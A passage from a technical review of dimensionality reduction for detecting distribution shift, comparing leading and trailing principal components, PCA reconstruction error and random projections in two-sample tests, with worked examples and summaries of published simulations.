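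The Menelaus code also has a flaw unrelated to the argument for PCA. Its default score evaluates each window's estimated density at that window's own points, then compares the two lists of values position by position. Moving every point in a window by the same amount leaves its list unchanged, so a pure mean shift no longer affects the score once the test window has filled with shifted data. The alternative setting, which compares histograms with common bins, does not have this problem.

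### Cutting off a kernel test

Cui, Li and Song (2025), in *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis*, carry the same idea over to MMD. A kernel implicitly describes each input by a large, often infinite, set of features, and squared MMD is the squared distance between the average features of the two distributions. Cui and colleagues split this distance along the eigenfunctions e₁, e₂, … of the kernel, which play the part of principal components in the feature space:

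MMD² = Σ (E[e_i(X)] − E[e_i(Y)])².

Here X is a reference input, Y is a new input and E is an average over the distribution. The test keeps the first d terms of the sum. If the shift lies entirely in those terms, dropping the others removes noise without removing signal, and the test's power rises.

The argument about reliable estimates takes an exact form here. Let P be the projection onto the first d eigenfunctions and P̂ its estimate from N pooled inputs. For a kernel with a maximum value of 1, such as the Gaussian, Cui and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ),

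‖P̂ − P‖² ≤ 32τ / (N(λ_d − λ_{d+1})²),

provided that N exceeds 128τ/(λ_d − λ_{d+1})². The difference λ_d − λ_{d+1} is the eigengap, the drop in eigenvalue at the cut. Halving it quadruples the data needed for the same bound. Since the eigenvalues typically fall quickly towards zero, the gaps between late ones are tiny, and the sample can't separate those directions well.

The bound explains why early cuts are safer, but it guarantees nothing at the sample size used in the main simulations, N = 200. At that size, 95% confidence would require an eigengap of at least 1.54, which is impossible because the eigenvalues of a Gaussian kernel sum to 1. Evidence that the method works on small samples therefore has to come from the simulations.

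In their main simulations, Cui and colleagues drew 100 inputs per sample, with 50 to 1,000 variables. In most settings, a tenth of the variables differed between the samples. The truncated tests had false-alarm rates between 3.6% and 6.3%. With 100 variables, when the variance of the affected ones fell from 1 to 0.8, the test with d = 1 had 46% power. A version that uses extra data to choose d had 32%, and no competing test had substantial power.

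Part of this advantage comes from the kernel's bandwidth, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With 1,000 variables and the usual median rule, standard MMD detected the same change in variance 10% of the time, while the test with d = 1 detected it every time. Truncation made the test less dependent on a good bandwidth, but standard MMD also detected the shift 97% of the time when given a larger fixed bandwidth.

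The result reversed for pure mean shifts. When a tenth of the variables moved by 0.6 standard deviations, the test with d = 1 had a power of 4% to 6%, no better than its false-alarm rate. The version that chose d from the data kept more terms and reached 84% to 100%. Cui and colleagues suggest that mean shifts probably spread over several eigen-directions, but symmetry explains the failure at d = 1 more exactly. The first eigenfunction is positive everywhere and, when the sample sizes are equal, symmetric about the midpoint between the two means. Reflection through that point swaps the two distributions, so the eigenfunction has the same average under both and the first term is zero. With 100 inputs in one sample and 10 in the other, the symmetry disappears, and the same test did detect some mean shifts.

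Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their test has only "trivial power" if the signal lies in the trailing components, though they believe standard MMD would also do poorly then because those components are noisy. They say signals are often concentrated in the leading components in practice, but they support this with their own simulations, which cannot establish how often it happens in real data. On three gene-expression datasets, the truncated test and standard MMD both rejected every time at the 5% level, so those results don't show how often it happens either.

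These results support ordinary PCA only by analogy. In most of the simulations the variables were independent and had similar variances, so PCA on the inputs would have had little basis for ranking one direction above another. Cui and colleagues also compute the eigenfunctions from the pooled samples, which lets a large enough shift create a leading direction of its own. This cannot happen when PCA is fitted on old data. Even pooling would rarely make PCA keep a small shift that it would otherwise discard. In the 100-direction example, a shift along a trailing direction would have to be about 12 standard deviations long before pooled PCA ranked that direction among the ten leading components.

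### Image changes that leading components tend to lose

Independent noise of equal strength in every pixel is hard to detect in the leading components because their variance is already large. For CIFAR-10, 32 of the 3,072 components receive only about 1% of the variance that the noise adds. NannyML's documentation treats ignoring random noise as an advantage of PCA, which it is unless the noise level has changed.

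In most photographs, coarse patterns of light and dark vary far more than fine detail, so the leading components are mostly coarse. For idealized 32 × 32 pixel grey images with the same statistics at every position, the first 32 components would be wave patterns with up to about three cycles across the image. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel lowers the variance of a three-cycle pattern by 29% and that of a ten-cycle pattern by 98%. The leading components therefore capture some of the blur but not its strongest effect, and they would capture less of a change confined to the finest detail.

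When PCA reduces D dimensions to K, a change in a single pixel value keeps a fraction K/D of its squared length, averaged over all positions. For CIFAR-10, this is about 1%. A test must then detect what remains against the large variance of the leading scores. A mark covering more pixels loses less because its pixels add up within a smooth pattern. PCA removes a mark entirely if it appears only where the training images never varied, as with a new text label in a corner that was always black. Those pixels have zero covariance with all others, so every component with positive variance gives them zero weight, and the label doesn't change the codes.

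## The case for keeping the directions of least variance

In *PCA Feature Extraction for Change Detection in Multidimensional Unlabelled Streaming Data* (2012), Kuncheva and Faithfull kept only the components that held the last 10% of the variance, because a pilot experiment had shown, contrary to their expectation, that these detected change better than the leading components. They simulated broken sensors in 26 datasets by setting some variables to zero, and measured how closely a change score tracked a classifier's accuracy. With a quarter of the variables at zero, the score tracked accuracy significantly better with the trailing components than with the raw data on 13 datasets, and significantly worse on none.

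Two years later, *PCA Feature Extraction for Change Detection in Multidimensional Unlabeled Data* (Kuncheva and Faithfull, 2014) added a theoretical argument and a larger experiment.

### Blind changes

The argument concerns changes that are "blind" to the distribution of the data and to the class labels, such as a sensor that fails and sends random noise, or signals that leak into one another. For a mean shift, "blind" here means that the shift is equally likely to be in any direction.

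They measure the effect of a change on a component by the Bhattacharyya distance between its old and new distributions, which is −ln ∫√(p(y)q(y)) dy and equals zero when the two are identical. If a Gaussian component with variance σ² moves by d, the distance is

d²/(8σ²).

The distance is one eighth of the squared standardized shift. If the leading component has a standard deviation of 3 and the trailing one 0.5, a shift of length 1 gives a distance of 0.014 along the leading component and 0.5 along the trailing one, which is 36 times as large.

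Most shifts move both components. A shift of length d at an angle θ to the leading axis moves the leading component by d cos θ and the trailing one by d sin θ. Since their standard deviations are 3 and 0.5, the trailing component is more sensitive when sin θ/0.5 exceeds cos θ/3, which means tan θ exceeds 1/6, or θ exceeds 9.5°. The same threshold applies in each quarter turn, so the trailing component is more sensitive for 89.5% of directions. This share depends only on the ratio of the standard deviations and falls to 50% as they become equal.

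Kuncheva and Faithfull prove a similar result for rotations of the data by any angle except multiples of 90°. If the same two components rotate by 10°, the variance along the old leading axis falls from 9 to 8.7, while the variance along the old trailing axis rises from 0.25 to 0.51.

A third proof covers changes that add the same amount to both standard deviations. The trailing component again changes more, but this follows almost directly from the assumption, because the same amount is larger relative to a smaller standard deviation.

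### The experiment with 35 datasets

For each dataset, Kuncheva and Faithfull standardized the variables, drew a window of 50 inputs as the reference sample and fitted PCA on it. They then compared the reference sample with other windows of 50 inputs, with and without an artificial change. They made the change either by shuffling the values of some variables among the inputs in the window, or by shuffling whole variables, so that one variable's readings appeared in another's place.

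Their change score was the semi-parametric log-likelihood criterion. It sorts the inputs of one window into three clusters and estimates the covariance within the clusters. It then measures how far each input of the other window is from the nearest cluster centre, using the squared Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance by the data's own variation. It averages these distances, repeats the calculation with the windows swapped and keeps the larger result. They used the AUROC to measure how well the score separated changed windows from unchanged ones, without setting an alarm threshold.

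Dropping the components that held the first 90% or 95% of the variance gave a significantly higher AUROC than the raw data, while keeping all components gave a significantly lower one. The paper suggests that PCA made the clustering worse, but it is hard to see how, because PCA with all components only rotates the data, which changes neither the distances that the clustering uses nor the Mahalanobis distances. Numerical problems seem a more likely cause, since some datasets had 57 or 60 variables and 50 inputs are too few to determine a covariance matrix of that size.

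A second experiment tested whether alarms would coincide with harm to a standard classifier, the support vector machine, by correlating the score with its accuracy. The components holding the last 5% of the variance gave a significantly stronger correlation than the raw data on 26 of the 35 datasets for shuffled values and on 32 for shuffled variables. The raw data did significantly better on three and two datasets, respectively.

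Both kinds of change favour the trailing components, however. Shuffling a variable's values within a window leaves its distribution unchanged and destroys only its relation to the other variables. If two variables have a correlation of 0.9 and one of them is shuffled, the leading component's variance falls from 1.9 to 1, while the trailing component's rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1. Shuffling whole variables also mainly changes their relations, because standardization has already given them the same mean and variance. The experiment therefore supports using trailing components to detect broken relations between variables, but provides little evidence about mean shifts.

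The method also didn't always compress the data much. Covering the last 5% of the variance took about 40 components for a sonar dataset with 60 variables, and about 32 for satellite images with 36 variables.

### Starting from changes in the original variables

Tveten objects that Kuncheva and Faithfull describe how the components change without asking which changes in the original variables would cause this. An operator wants to know, for example, what happens to the components when one sensor becomes noisier. Tveten therefore starts with two standardized Gaussian variables and works out how a change in their means, variances or correlation affects each component. For positively correlated variables, he finds the following:

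| Change in the original variables | More sensitive component |
|---|---|
| One mean moves | Trailing |
| Both means move equally in opposite directions | Trailing |
| Both means move equally in the same direction | Leading |
| Both standard deviations change by the same factor | Neither |
| One variance rises | Trailing |
| One variance falls | Leading, in most cases |
| The correlation changes | Trailing, unless it changes sign and becomes stronger |

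When both means move in the same direction by different amounts, the result depends on how different the amounts are. At a correlation of 0.9, the leading component is more sensitive if the smaller movement is at least 63% of the larger. At a correlation of 0.5, 27% is enough. (These figures come from comparing the standardized shifts directly. The general condition in Tveten's paper contains a slip in the algebra, with 4/|ρ| in place of 2/|ρ|, but his results for the cases in the table are correct.)

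Rises and falls in one variable's variance affect the components differently. Suppose two standardized variables have a correlation of 0.5, so that their components have variances of 1.5 and 0.5. If one variable's standard deviation doubles, the leading component's variance grows 2.3 times and the trailing component's grows 3 times. If it halves, the leading component's variance falls by 42% but the trailing component's falls by only 25%, because the trailing component is the difference between the variables, and they cancel each other less well once one of them has shrunk. At correlations above 0.87, this effect can make a steep enough fall in one variable's variance show up more in the trailing component. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation would have to fall below 49% of its old value.

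For 20 and 100 variables, Tveten ran simulations in which he drew correlation matrices at random and changed the means, standard deviations or correlations of anywhere from two to all of the variables. Trailing components were the most sensitive on average to each type of change, whether it affected few variables or many. But the sensitivity of any one component varied widely between simulations, so the average is a poor guide to a particular dataset and change.

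The averages also depend on how he drew the matrices. He gave every possible correlation matrix the same probability, which for 100 variables produces correlations typically only about 0.1 in size and negative as often as positive. The matrices nonetheless have some directions with almost no variance, much like a correlation matrix estimated from about as many noise inputs as there are variables. Almost any change stands out along such directions. Neighbouring pixels in photographs have strong, mostly positive correlations, so the averages may not carry over to images.

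### Choosing components by their sensitivity

If the best components depend on the data and on the change, an operator can calculate which ones to keep. Tveten and Glad (2019), in *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections*, call their procedure tailored PCA:

1. Estimate the correlation matrix from training data and compute all the components.
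2. Describe the changes of interest as a probability distribution, for example equal chances of a change in mean, variance or correlation, affecting at most half of the variables.
3. Draw thousands of changes from this distribution and calculate how far each one moves each component, measured by the Hellinger distance.
4. Count how often each component is the most sensitive of all.
5. Keep the smallest set of components that together come first in a chosen share of the draws, such as 99%.

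The simulations used streams of 100 variables with 200 training inputs, 30 correlation matrices and 108 combinations of type, size and extent of change. The detector examined inputs one at a time, with a 1% chance of a false alarm in the first 100. The table gives the average number of inputs each method needed to detect a change at its best setting. The last column is for a detector that monitors the mean and variance of each raw variable.

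| Correlations | Change | Leading components | Trailing components | Tailored PCA | Raw variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Mean | 27.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 15.2 |
| Strong | Variance | 198.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| Strong | Correlation | 50.2 | 10.8 | 22.4 | Cannot detect |
| Weak | Mean | 20.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 16.0 |
| Weak | Variance | 184.3 | 158.8 | 154.8 | 8.3 |
| Weak | Correlation | 30.0 | 28.5 | 52.3 | Cannot detect |

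When correlations were strong, monitoring the two components of least variance was enough to detect even small changes in the mean or variance of two out of 100 variables almost immediately. When correlations were weak, the components' variances differed less and the advantage nearly disappeared. In that case, every reduction was far slower to detect changes in variance than monitoring the raw variables. The leading components did best when 20 were kept, the most that Tveten and Glad tried, so keeping more might have narrowed the gap.

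Tailored PCA detected changes no faster than the trailing components in these simulations, because it usually chose nearly the same ones. It did better on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 measured variables and 20 kinds of fault. To allow for dependence over time, Tveten and Glad joined six successive readings into one input of 312 numbers. About 20 tailored components detected every fault sooner on average than the 20 components of least variance. In a test that ended after 800 readings, the average delay for one fault was between 10 and 20 readings with tailored components, depending on the assumed changes, and 758 with the trailing ones. The 20 leading components raised false alarms in 15.6% of runs, against a target of 1%, because their values drifted slowly even when the plant was working normally.

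### Monitoring what PCA fails to rebuild

Trailing components can also contribute to a test without being examined one by one. PCA can rebuild each input from its K scores, and the part it fails to rebuild is called the residual. If y_j is the score on component j, the squared length of the residual is the sum of the squared scores on the components that PCA discarded:

Q = Σ_{j>K} y_j².

This is the squared reconstruction error, and also the squared distance from the input to the retained subspace. Jackson and Mudholkar (1979), in *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis*, devised tests on such residuals for single observations and for groups. They assumed a known covariance matrix, which they considered reasonable in many quality-control applications.

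Current drift tools use the same idea. NannyML's *Multivariate Drift Detection* describes a detector that fits PCA on the standardized reference data and by default keeps enough components for 65% of the variance. The detector averages the distance between inputs and their reconstructions over each batch, and raises an alert when that average is more than three standard deviations from the reference mean. In the documentation's example, the correlation between two features changes from positive to negative, but each feature's own distribution stays the same. Checks on single features don't detect this, but the reconstruction error changes clearly. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* also documents a detector based on reconstruction error.

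The residual reveals changes that the scores on the leading components miss. For example, if a text label appears in a corner that was always black, PCA cannot reconstruct it, so all of its squared brightness is added to Q. The residual also reveals added noise. In the 100-direction example with ten components kept, Q averages 22.5 with a standard deviation of 3.4. Adding noise of variance 0.25 in every direction doubles the average to 45, an increase of more than six standard deviations, so a few inputs are enough to detect it.

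Real gas-sensor data in *Anchor PCA* (2026) show a change of this kind. The dataset has 13,910 recordings from 16 chemical sensors, summarized by 128 features and divided into ten batches by date. These sensors drift as they age or become contaminated. Twenty principal components fitted on the first six batches explained 98.1% of the variance in those batches but only 75.5% in the last four. The share of variance in the discarded subspace therefore rose from about 2% to about 25%. The paper doesn't run a two-sample test on the residual, but a change this large should be easy to detect.

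Adding all the discarded scores into one number, Q, can also make a shift harder to detect. A mean shift of d along discarded components raises the average of Q only by the squared length of d. In the 100-direction example, a shift of 0.3 along one trailing direction raises it by 0.09. With 200 inputs per sample, comparing the two averages of Q then has about 6% power, while the chi-squared test on the 90 trailing directions had 75%. Comparing averages would need about 22,000 inputs per sample to reach 80% power. The chi-squared test does better because it averages the scores before squaring, so random variation around the mean largely cancels.

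Opposite changes in variance can also cancel in the average of Q. If the variance rises from 0.25 to 0.40 along half of the trailing directions and falls to 0.10 along the other half, the average stays at 22.5. A test on the average could not detect this change, but a KS test on the individual values of Q could, because their spread increases.

Q can also lose power because the discarded components with the most variance dominate it. SAS's *Relationship of Principal Components to Multivariate Control Charts* explains that Hotelling's T² on all components divides each squared score by its component's variance before summing, a step Q leaves out. In the example, a 65% rule would keep nine of the ten leading directions. Compared with keeping all ten, this raises the standard deviation of Q from 3.4 to 13.2, so a test on its average needs about 15 times as many inputs to detect the same increase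 along the trailing directions. *A Neighborhood-Assisted Hotelling's T² Test for High-Dimensional Means* (Li, Qiu and Li, 2017) considers tests for mean shifts that multiply the data by some power of the covariance matrix and sum the squares, including the unweighted sum. It proves that, under certain conditions, dividing by the true covariance gives the best power among these tests.

The residual also doesn't measure changes within the retained subspace. NannyML's tutorial *Comparing Multivariate Drift Detection Algorithms on Real-World Data* compares two half-years of hourly air-quality readings from an Italian city. Reconstruction error raised no alert, even though the seasons differed, while a classifier trained to distinguish the two periods did. But with batches of 1,000 readings, the classifier also raised alerts within the reference period, so the tutorial is weak evidence that reconstruction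 error missed a real shift.

### Which shifts to expect

The argument for trailing components depends on the assumption that a shift's size has nothing to do with how much the data already vary in its direction. Li, Aue and colleagues (2016), in *An adaptable generalization of Hotelling's T² test in high dimension*, provide a way to vary this assumption. They treat the mean shift as random, with average zero and a covariance proportional to

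π₀I + π₁S + π₂S²,

where S is the covariance matrix of the data and the weights π express what the operator expects. If only π₀ is positive, the shift is equally likely in every direction, as in the argument for blind changes. If only π₁ is positive, the typical shift along a component is proportional to its standard deviation. If only π₂ is positive, it is proportional to the variance.

The expected signal in a component is the expected squared shift divided by the variance. It is therefore proportional to 1/σ² in the first case, the same for all components in the second, and proportional to σ² in the third. The following figures are for the 100-direction example, with a total signal of 36 divided among the components in these proportions.

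| Typical shift along a component | Share of signal in the 10 leading directions | Power, 10 leading | Power, 90 trailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all components | 0.3% | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Proportional to standard deviation | 10% | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Proportional to variance | 80% | 0.98 | 0.14 |

In the middle row, no component is better than any other. The 90 trailing directions have more power than the ten leading ones only because there are more of them, and any ten of the trailing directions would have the same power as the leading ten, 0.19. An operator who can keep only ten components should choose trailing ones in the first case and leading ones in the third.

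The two camps therefore disagree mainly about which shifts are likely. This can't be settled mathematically, but we can calculate the effect of a particular cause, such as a change in the mix of patients. Suppose two groups of patients have means that differ by a vector g, and the first group's share of the data changes from s to s + t. The overall mean then moves by tg. But the difference between the groups already contributes to the variance in the reference data, so the mean moves by at most t/√(s(1 − s)) reference standard deviations along any direction. If the share rises from 50% to 70%, this limit is 0.4. A trailing component approaches the limit only if it separates the two groups almost completely, and low variance alone is not enough. By contrast, a faulty sensor can move a trailing component by any number of standard deviations.

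As with weight and height, the units matter here. When variables have no common unit, calling a reduction "blind" means nothing until the operator chooses a scale.

Some real changes also lie along high-variance directions. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 methods for flagging single unusual images, including photographs of skin lesions with ink marks on them. One method, the Mahalanobis score, uses the internal features of a classifier and gives less weight to directions with high variance. Its AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Differences in the colour of the marks lay mostly along high-variance directions, and the paper proposes this as the reason why such methods are worse at detecting marks in unfamiliar colours. The study shows that a detector can lose useful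 information by giving high-variance directions little weight, but it concerns single images and the features of a trained network, so it doesn't show how a two-sample test on pixels would behave.

### Poor estimates and sensor noise

Estimation error weakens the case for trailing components in practice. Tveten and Glad draw attention to a standard formula for the error in an estimated component. With n training inputs, the estimate of component j mixes in some of component l, and the variance of the mixing weight is approximately

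λ_jλ_l / (n(λ_j − λ_l)²).

Trailing components are hard to estimate when their eigenvalues lie close together, as they often do. Their small variance is not itself a problem, because multiplying both eigenvalues by the same factor doesn't change the formula's result. With 200 inputs, the formula gives 0.03 for eigenvalues of 9 and 6, so the estimates are fairly accurate. For 0.25 and 0.24 it gives 3, which is impossible for a weight between −1 and 1, so the sample cannot distinguish the two components. Reaching 0.03 for this pair would take about 20,000 inputs. This difficulty matters less for a test that uses the whole trailing subspace than for one that selects the last two components.

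Tveten and Glad allow for error in the estimated components when they set the alarm threshold. They simulate new training sets from the estimated distribution, refit PCA on each and record how often the detector raises a false alarm. This controls the false alarm rate if the assumed distribution is right, but it doesn't make the components more accurate.

Another remedy is to give the trailing components less weight without dropping them. *Cauchy-Combined Hettmansperger-Randles Location Tests in High Dimensions* (2026) describes ridge regularization, which adds a constant to every estimated eigenvalue before the test divides by it. In the 100-direction example, 200 inputs gave trailing estimates between about 0.03 and 0.7. Dividing by these estimates gives the component with the smallest estimate 23 times the weight of the one with the largest. Adding 0.25 to both estimates reduces this ratio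 to 3.4. A very large constant gives all components the same weight, so the leading ones dominate again. Li, Aue and colleagues choose the constant that maximizes power for the shifts the operator expects, and they also combine tests for several such expectations.

More data does not help if the trailing components contain only sensor noise. An alarm then means that the noise has changed, which may not affect the model. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) reports a similar problem with measures that compare a neural network's internal representations before and after small changes to its weights. One such measure, the Procrustes distance, sums differences over all directions, including the many with little variance. After a weight change that altered accuracy by about 0.08%, it registered 37 times as much drift as a measure based on the ranking of distances between inputs. Those experiments changed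 the network rather than its inputs, but a test that gives full weight to low-variance directions can be oversensitive for the same reason.

Kuncheva and Faithfull reply that PCA ignores the class labels, so a component with little variance may still be important for telling the classes apart. A hairline fracture, for example, affects few pixels of an X-ray. The correlations they report with classifier accuracy support this for variables whose relations break down. Whether it holds for images depends on what the components with the least variance contain. Rounding pixel values to whole grey levels adds an error with a variance of about 1/12, so components with about that much variance may contain little except rounding error. A change in the software that stores the images could then set off an alarm on its own.

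## The case for random projections

Keeping the leading or trailing principal components requires a guess about where shifts will lie. Random projection avoids this guess because its K directions are chosen at random, without using any data.

### Gaussian projections

The standard version works as follows:

1. Draw K × D independent weights from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/K, and arrange them in a K × D matrix R.
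2. Save R, so that both samples go through the same map.
3. Replace each input x by its code Rx. Each of the K numbers is a weighted sum of all D variables.

For CIFAR-10 with K = 32, this takes 98,304 weights and no training images.

If the mean moves by a nonzero vector d, each number in the code produced by a Gaussian projection R moves by a random amount with mean 0 and variance ‖d‖²/K. The distribution of these movements depends on the length of d but not its direction. All K movements are exactly zero with probability zero, so the projection almost surely does not erase the shift. PCA does not guarantee this. Each draw of R does erase shifts in a subspace of D − K dimensions, but a shift that arises independently of the draw has probability zero of lying in that subspace.

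### What the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma promises

The usual theoretical support for random projections is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. *Sparse Random Matrices for Dimensionality Reduction* (Mackenzie, 2025) summarizes the lemma as showing that a set of points in a high-dimensional space can be mapped to fewer dimensions while approximately preserving the distances between them, with high probability.

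The reason is simple for Gaussian weights. The squared length of a projected vector equals its original squared length times the average of K squared standard normal variables. That average has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/K), so it stays close to 1 when K is large. The chance of a large error for any one pair of points falls exponentially with K, so K only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of points. A common explicit version says that N points need

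K ≥ 4 ln N / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

dimensions to keep every squared distance within a factor of 1 ± ε. The original dimension D doesn't appear.

However, the constants are large. For 2,000 images and an error of 10%, the formula requires about 6,500 dimensions, more than twice the number in a CIFAR-10 image. Even if the allowed error is close to 100%, it requires at least 182. With K = 32, the lemma therefore guarantees nothing for samples of this size, and a single squared distance has a typical error of 25%.

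Even with enough dimensions, the lemma guarantees only that the projection approximately preserves distances, not that a test will be powerful. Power depends on how large the shift is relative to the variation in the data, and the projection preserves that variation along with the shift. A Gaussian kernel depends only on distances, so if the projection preserved them all almost exactly, the MMD test would give nearly the same result on the codes as on the raw inputs. The projection would reduce computation but would not increase the test's power.

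Randomly projecting the data to few dimensions weakens the test. In the earlier example, a shift along one of 3,072 axes raises the average squared distance in the raw data by 0.0064 standard deviations of the individual distances. A random projection to 32 dimensions keeps 1/96 of the squared shift on average, which lowers this figure to 0.00065. A reduction that happened to keep the shifted axis would raise it to 0.06.

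### The price in the 100-direction example

In the example with ten leading directions of variance 9 and 90 trailing ones of variance 0.25, each random coordinate mixes all 112.5 units of variance. A shift of 0.6 standard deviations along a trailing direction has a squared length of 0.09. The squared standardized shift is 0.36 along that direction, but only 0.09/112.5, or 0.0008, along a typical random coordinate. A test on that one coordinate would need 450 times as many inputs to have the same signal. If the shift is instead 0.6 standard deviations along a leading direction, the squared standardized shift falls less, from 0.36 to 0.029.

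A joint test on several random coordinates does better than these figures suggest. The coordinates share the variation along the leading directions, so they are correlated, and the test can use some of them to subtract shared variation from the others. A standard approximation for large random matrices gives the average share of the signal that survives along a direction of variance v as

v/(v + κ),

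where κ is the number that makes the shares of all D directions add up to K. For K = 10, κ is about 5.6, so about 60% of the signal survives for a leading shift and 4% for a trailing one. For K = 50, the shares are 97% and 45%. With 200 inputs per sample and a known covariance matrix, a draw that keeps the average share gives the chi-squared test the following power.

| Reduction | Shift along a leading direction | Shift along a trailing direction |
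|---|---|---|
| PCA, 10 leading components | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian projection to 10 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Gaussian projection to 50 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| None (all 100 directions) | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The formula shows that random projections treat shifts of equal length alike but keep a larger share of the signal when the shift lies along a direction with more variance. The claim that they have no preferred directions therefore needs qualifying. PCA with leading components also favours high-variance directions, but more strongly. The preference of random projections also depends on units, since a random mixture of weight in kilograms and height in millimetres is almost entirely height.

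The KS test with Bonferroni correction can't use these correlations. After a projection to ten dimensions, the largest of the ten gaps between the true cumulative distributions is typically about 0.11 for the leading shift and 0.02 for the trailing one. The test requires an observed gap of 0.173, so it would usually miss both. On the ten leading principal components, the true gap for the leading shift was 0.236. Random projections therefore depend more on the choice of test than PCA does.

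### Hotelling's test after a projection

Lopes and colleagues built a joint test of this kind for data with more variables than observations. Hotelling's test requires inverting an estimated covariance matrix, which is impossible when D exceeds N = n + m − 2, so they project both samples to K < N dimensions with one random Gaussian matrix and run the test on the projected data. If the original data are Gaussian, the threshold from the F distribution is exact for every draw of the matrix, so the false-alarm rate is exactly 5%.

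Let Δ² = (Rd)ᵀ(RSRᵀ)⁻¹(Rd) be the signal in the codes before multiplying by the factor for sample size. For large samples and small shifts, Lopes and colleagues show that the power at a 5% false-alarm rate is approximately

Φ(−1.645 + b(1 − b) √((1 − y)/(2y)) √N Δ²),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, b = n/N is the reference sample's share of the data and y = K/N. If Δ² is zero, the formula gives 5%.

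The formula also suggests how to choose K. A larger K keeps more of the signal, and when all directions have equal variance, Δ² grows in proportion to K. But a larger K also leaves fewer observations for each entry of the covariance matrix, so the factor √((1 − y)/(2y)) falls. With equal variances, the product of Δ² and this factor is proportional to √(y(1 − y)), which is largest at y = 1/2. Choosing K = N/10 or K = 9N/10 instead would make the term added to −1.645 inside Φ only 60% as large.

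Lopes and colleagues tested this with 50 observations per sample and 200 variables. Of five values of K between about N/10 and 9N/10, N/2 was best when all variances were equal and close to the best when the variances fell quickly. Setting K to N/2 for two samples of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images would give about 1,000 dimensions, far more than 32.

They compared their test with two others that ignore correlation. Chen and Qin's test is based on the squared length of the difference between the sample means, without dividing by any variance. Srivastava and Du's test first divides each variable's difference by that variable's standard deviation. Both work when there are more variables than observations.

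According to the theory, the projection test beats Chen and Qin's test when N is large compared with the effective dimension of the data,

(Σ v_j)² / Σ v_j²,

where v_j is the variance along component j. The effective dimension equals D when all variances are equal and approaches 1 when one component dominates. It is 15.5 in the 100-direction example. Beating Srivastava and Du's test also requires correlation between the variables. If they are uncorrelated, the proved condition fails once D grows faster than N.

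Both comparisons assume that the shift is equally likely to lie in any direction, as does Kuncheva and Faithfull's argument for trailing components. An operator who expects shifts along the leading components therefore can't rely on either comparison. The comparisons also guarantee little at realistic sizes. In the simulations, K was 49 and D was 200, and at that ratio the theorem would require N to be about 60 times the effective dimension. The effective dimension was 25 to 54, but N was 98.

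The simulations are therefore better evidence than the theorems. The projection test separated shifted from unshifted samples better than all its competitors, including MMD, in the three of five settings where the variables were correlated. Srivastava and Du's test did best in the two settings with uncorrelated variables.

The team also made 1,680 comparisons between groups of about 50 cancer patients, each on a set of 75 to 128 genes. In 504 of these, both groups had the same cancer, so an alarm counted as false. All the tests for means separated different cancers from identical ones perfectly, so only their false-alarm rates were left to compare. At a nominal rate of 1%, the projection test had a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, and Srivastava and Du's test had a rate of 3%. At a nominal rate of 0.1%, the figures were 0% and 2%. Lopes and colleagues suggest that the projection test benefited from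 exact thresholds, and from the fact that weighted sums of many variables tend to be close to Gaussian even when the variables are not.

Ouyang and colleagues object that the power given by the formula can be very low. Lopes and colleagues assume that the total signal per observation shrinks as the samples grow. Under that assumption, if no direction has a variance near zero or extremely large and N grows no faster than D^(2/3), the projected signal becomes negligible and the power falls to the false-alarm rate. This is consistent with the formula, which gives 5% when Δ² vanishes. But the two results imply that a single projection needs either strongly unequal variances or a strong shift.

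### Averaging over many draws

The result also depends on which random projection is drawn. In the earlier example with 100 directions of equal variance, projecting to ten dimensions keeps a signal of 3.6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 between draws. The power would be about 0.12 for a draw one standard deviation below average and 0.27 for a draw one standard deviation above.

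Srivastava, Li and Ruppert (2014), in *RAPTT*, note that two random projections can therefore lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. To avoid this, they run Hotelling's test on many projections and average the p-values. The average needs a threshold above 0.05 because, without a shift, each p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, so the average of many lies near 0.5 and varies less than a single one. In their example with 40 tumour and 22 normal samples of colon tissue, an average below 0.426 was significant at the 5% level. They find the threshold by simulating Gaussian data without a shift, which works because the distribution of the average doesn't depend on the true mean or covariance.

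Their main simulations used 5,000 projections per test. With 200 variables, K was 43 and each sample had 50 observations; with 1,000 variables, K was 62 and each sample had 70. The table shows the power when a quarter of the variables shift and the total signal is the same for every covariance structure.

| Variables | D | Averaged projections | Chen and Qin | Srivastava and Du |
|---|---|---|---|---|
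| Independent, equal variances | 200 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Independent, equal variances | 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Independent, a few large variances | 200 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Independent, a few large variances | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Neighbours correlated at 0.4 | 200 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Neighbours correlated at 0.4 | 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Blocks of 25 correlated at 0.15 | 200 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
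| Blocks of 25 correlated at 0.15 | 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Averaging projections clearly outperformed both other tests only for correlated variables in 1,000 dimensions, and the advantage there was modest. The difference was larger on the colon data. When Srivastava and colleagues kept a random quarter of each sample, their test still rejected with a median p-value of zero to the precision of the simulation, while the medians for the two tests in the table were 0.45 and 0.47. This is one dataset, and its contrast between tumour and normal tissue is probably stronger than most shifts encountered in monitoring.

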